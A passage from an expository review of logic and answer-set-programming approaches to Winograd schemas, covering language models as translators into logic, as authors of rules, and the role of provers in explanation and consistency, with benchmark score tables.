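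### A hundred domains

Some subjects appear in more WinoGrande problems than thanking does. "Love" occurs in 1,351 problems, about 3%, and "hate" in 612, about 1%. Hong and Bennett estimate that around 100 such domains might cover almost all Winograd schemas, provided that the domains are separate and that each domain's principles can solve the problems its keywords select.

Both conditions are doubtful. Many sentences that contain "love" are about something else, such as a woman who loves cheese and therefore buys too much of it, and need a rule about shopping or digestion. A sentence can also belong to two domains whose principles disagree. More important, principles that cover a subject can still fail on many of its sentences. Five patterns fit 77% of the thanking problems when someone already knows how to read each one, but the program got only 38% of new sentences right. Even with a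 hundred domains of this quality, the language model would still have to handle most of the sentences.

The group published the study, which Hong and Bennett call a pilot, at a conference in 2021, and no study of a second domain seems to have followed. The paper on the councilmen instead analyses a single schema in more depth, and Bennett thanks Hong in it as a collaborator.

### The language model as translator

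K-Parser's errors held back both Sharma's system and Hong and Bennett's. By 2023 language models could produce formal statements well enough to replace it. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, gave GPT-3 a few example sentences with their translations and a short list of allowed terms. For example, "Max journeyed to the bathroom" becomes `go(Max, bathroom)`. GPT-3 produced the same statement, `top_right("C","D")`, from "C is directly north east of D" and "C is above D at 2 o'clock", although it needed a list of what each number on the clock means to translate clock positions. An answer set solver then combined these statements with hand-written rules.

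The rules were few and general. One states that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Another computes where an object is from the position of a second object and the direction between them, and Yang and colleagues used it in three different tests. The solver made a large difference:

| Test | GPT-3, answering directly | GPT-3, reasoning step by step | GPT-3 with solver |
|---|---|---|---|
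| bAbI, 20 kinds of question about simple stories | 80.3% | 86.2% | 99.99% |
| StepGame, one spatial relation | 55% | 61% | 92.6% |
| StepGame, five relations in a chain | 32% | 35% | 92.9% |

For StepGame, the first two columns come from 100 questions per chain length and the last from 1,000. GPT-3 got worse as the chain grew, but the solver did not, because an extra step is trivial for it. Models in 2026 reason over far longer chains without a solver, so the gap would now be much smaller.

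None of these tests consists of Winograd sentences. Two of the bAbI tasks involve pronouns, and GPT-3 with the solver got every question in them right, but there the pronoun refers to the nearest suitable person. A third test, about family relations, shows the difficulty better. The system got 363 of 400 questions right. Of the misses, 16 came from faulty questions and the other 21 were GPT-3's translation errors. In one, Watt and Celestine asked "their mother" whether they could play in the pool, and GPT-3 recorded one of them as the other's mother.

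For a Winograd sentence, that kind of decision is the whole problem. If the translator replaces "they" with "the councilmen", the solver has nothing left to work out. If the translator leaves "they" open, the solver needs a rule about fear and permits that somebody has already written. Spatial questions avoid this difficulty because the same few rules of geometry apply to thousands of them. Yang and colleagues similarly note, about their own work, that vast amounts of other commonsense knowledge are hard to obtain.

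Other groups have used the same division of labor on other tasks. In *Reliable Natural Language Understanding with Large Language Models and Answer Set Programming*, Rajasekharan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) applied it to qualitative reasoning, mathematical problems and goal-directed conversations, and found that smaller models gained most. Zeng (2025) goes furthest in *Reliable Conversational Agents under ASP Control that Understand Natural Language*, using the language model only to translate to and from logic while answer set programming runs the conversation. In *Logic-of-Thought* (2025), the model translates a whole logic puzzle, including its rules, into a program. This works because a puzzle's text includes its rules, which a schema's text never does.

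*Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) tested whether language models could also do the solver's part. It gave them answer set programs and asked what follows from each program, whether a proposed answer set is correct, and what the answer sets are. The models' success depended heavily on the program's form and its number of answer sets. A solver has no such trouble with small programs, which is an argument for keeping one in the system.

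### The language model as author of the rules

If writing axioms by hand was the bottleneck, a language model might write them instead. In an early large attempt in 2021, Peter West and colleagues had GPT-3 produce about 6.5 million commonsense statements about everyday events. The statements use "PersonX" and "PersonY" to show who does or feels what, which ConceptNet's links do not. A second model, trained on human judgments, then discarded the doubtful ones. People accepted about 96% of the 2.5 million statements in the most strictly filtered version, compared with about 87% in a similar collection written by people. West's group evaluated the statements' quality but did not use them to resolve pronouns.

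Lenat made a proposal of the same kind for Cyc in one of his last papers, written with Gary Marcus in 2023. A language model would suggest new assertions for Cyc and help translate English into Cyc's language. Cyc would check the model's answers against its knowledge and derive true statements for the model to train on. This would have addressed the old problem that Cyc could not read well enough to learn by itself. It remained a proposal, and the paper gives no scores on schemas or any other test.

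The best recent evidence that models can write rules comes from Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026), in *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*. They gave each model an empty file, 100 examples with answers, a solver and one hour to write rules that answer questions about pictures or short videos. The data already described each scene and question in logical form, so the model did not have to interpret any images. To answer whether a frisbee in a photograph is yellow, for example, the rules have to pick out the frisbees in the scene, check their color, and conclude "no" if nothing supports "yes".

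During the hour the model tried its rules on the examples, found out where they failed and changed them. On GQA, a test with real photographs, the finished rules had these scores on 200 new questions, averaged over three runs:

| Author of the rules | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.8% |
| Human authors | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | 41.8% |

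GPT-5's rules usually produced no answer. The same three successful models reached 100% on a simpler test with artificial scenes and 93% to 95% on videos of colliding objects. Higuera Ruiz and colleagues knew of no published hand-written rules for the video test. Showing the models hand-written rules for a different test barely affected these three and made GPT-5 worse. Most of the smaller models failed, often because they wrote malformed rules or stopped after one or two steps.

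Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 343 rules for GQA in an hour at most, whereas Lenat's team once estimated 80 minutes for a single Cyc rule. But much of Cyc's time went into finding out what people know. The GQA rules only state how to carry out a fixed set of operations, such as selecting objects or comparing colors, and the 100 examples use the same operations as the test. Winograd schemas have no such fixed set, and the next sentence may be about envy, anchors or ice cream.

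A model could instead write a new axiom for each schema. This might make the answer easier to check, but there is no reason to expect it to raise the score much. A model that can state the principle that settles a sentence has nearly always worked out the answer already, just as Sharma had resolved each pronoun before writing its rule. Principles that hold across many sentences would be more useful. The closest work seems to be a 2025 system by Santana and colleagues, which Higuera Ruiz and colleagues describe as learning rules one at a time to answer commonsense questions about stories.

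### Explanations, consistency and checkable steps

Models now score above 90% without logic, so the remaining case for logic concerns how a system reaches its answer. Ortiz and others had wanted contestants to explain their choices, which a logic solver can do without extra effort. The systems of Rajasekharan and colleagues, for example, can print a proof tree that lists the facts and rules behind a conclusion.

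He, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *WINOLOGIC*, used logic to find out how good other explanations are. They first criticized WinoWhy, whose online workers had accepted three reasons why "it" is the trophy when "it" is too large for the suitcase, among them that "the brown suitcase is too large", which contradicts the answer, and that "it is a game". For WinoLogic, a theorem prover called Z3 checked that the right answer follows from the formulas that experts had written. For the father who couldn't lift his son because "he" was too weak, the formulas amount to this:

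1. Somebody was not strong, and it was either the father or the son.
2. It was not possible for the father to lift the son.
3. It is possible for X to lift Y exactly when X is strong.
4. From 2 and 3, the father was not strong, so he fits the description in 1.

The experts translated formulas like the third into English and paired each translation with a false statement, such as that X can't lift Y if X is "way too strong". Six students agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time. Fourteen versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 scored between 48% and 57% with the main method, where guessing gives 50%. One was a large RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande, the combination that had scored 90% on the Winograd schemas.

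These models are small by the standards of 2026, and the test measured the probabilities they assigned to unfamiliar sentences about X and Y. We shouldn't assume the 57% also applies to models that can discuss a question at length.

Consistency is the easiest of logic's advantages to demonstrate. In two examples, Hong and Bennett inserted "not" into a schema, and BERT's answer stayed the same, whether or not it had originally been right. It took "he" to be Dan both when "he is very compassionate" and when "he is not compassionate". A rule that uses the property and handles negation correctly cannot make this mistake, though Sharma's graph matching did not handle negation correctly. By 2024, however, GPT-4 usually resolved both twins of a schema, so little inconsistency remained for rules to correct.

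Checkable steps make it easier to find the source of an error. Yang and colleagues went through 1,000 StepGame answers and found 108 that differed from the official ones. A score alone would have counted all 108 as the system's errors. But by inspecting the translated facts and the rules separately, they found that the official answer was wrong in 107 cases and that GPT-3 had made a translation mistake in the other.

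The prover checks only the step from the formulas to the answer. If the translation is wrong, as with Watt and Celestine, the proof is valid but its conclusion is false. The formulas themselves can also be wrong. WinoLogic's third statement makes strength sufficient for lifting anything, so a strong father could lift a house. In the twin sentence, where the son is too heavy, this axiom would imply that the father is weak. The derivation also doesn't show that the son is strong, so the weak one in the first statement could still be the son. Z3 accepted the axiom because it was only asked to confirm the right answer for one sentence.
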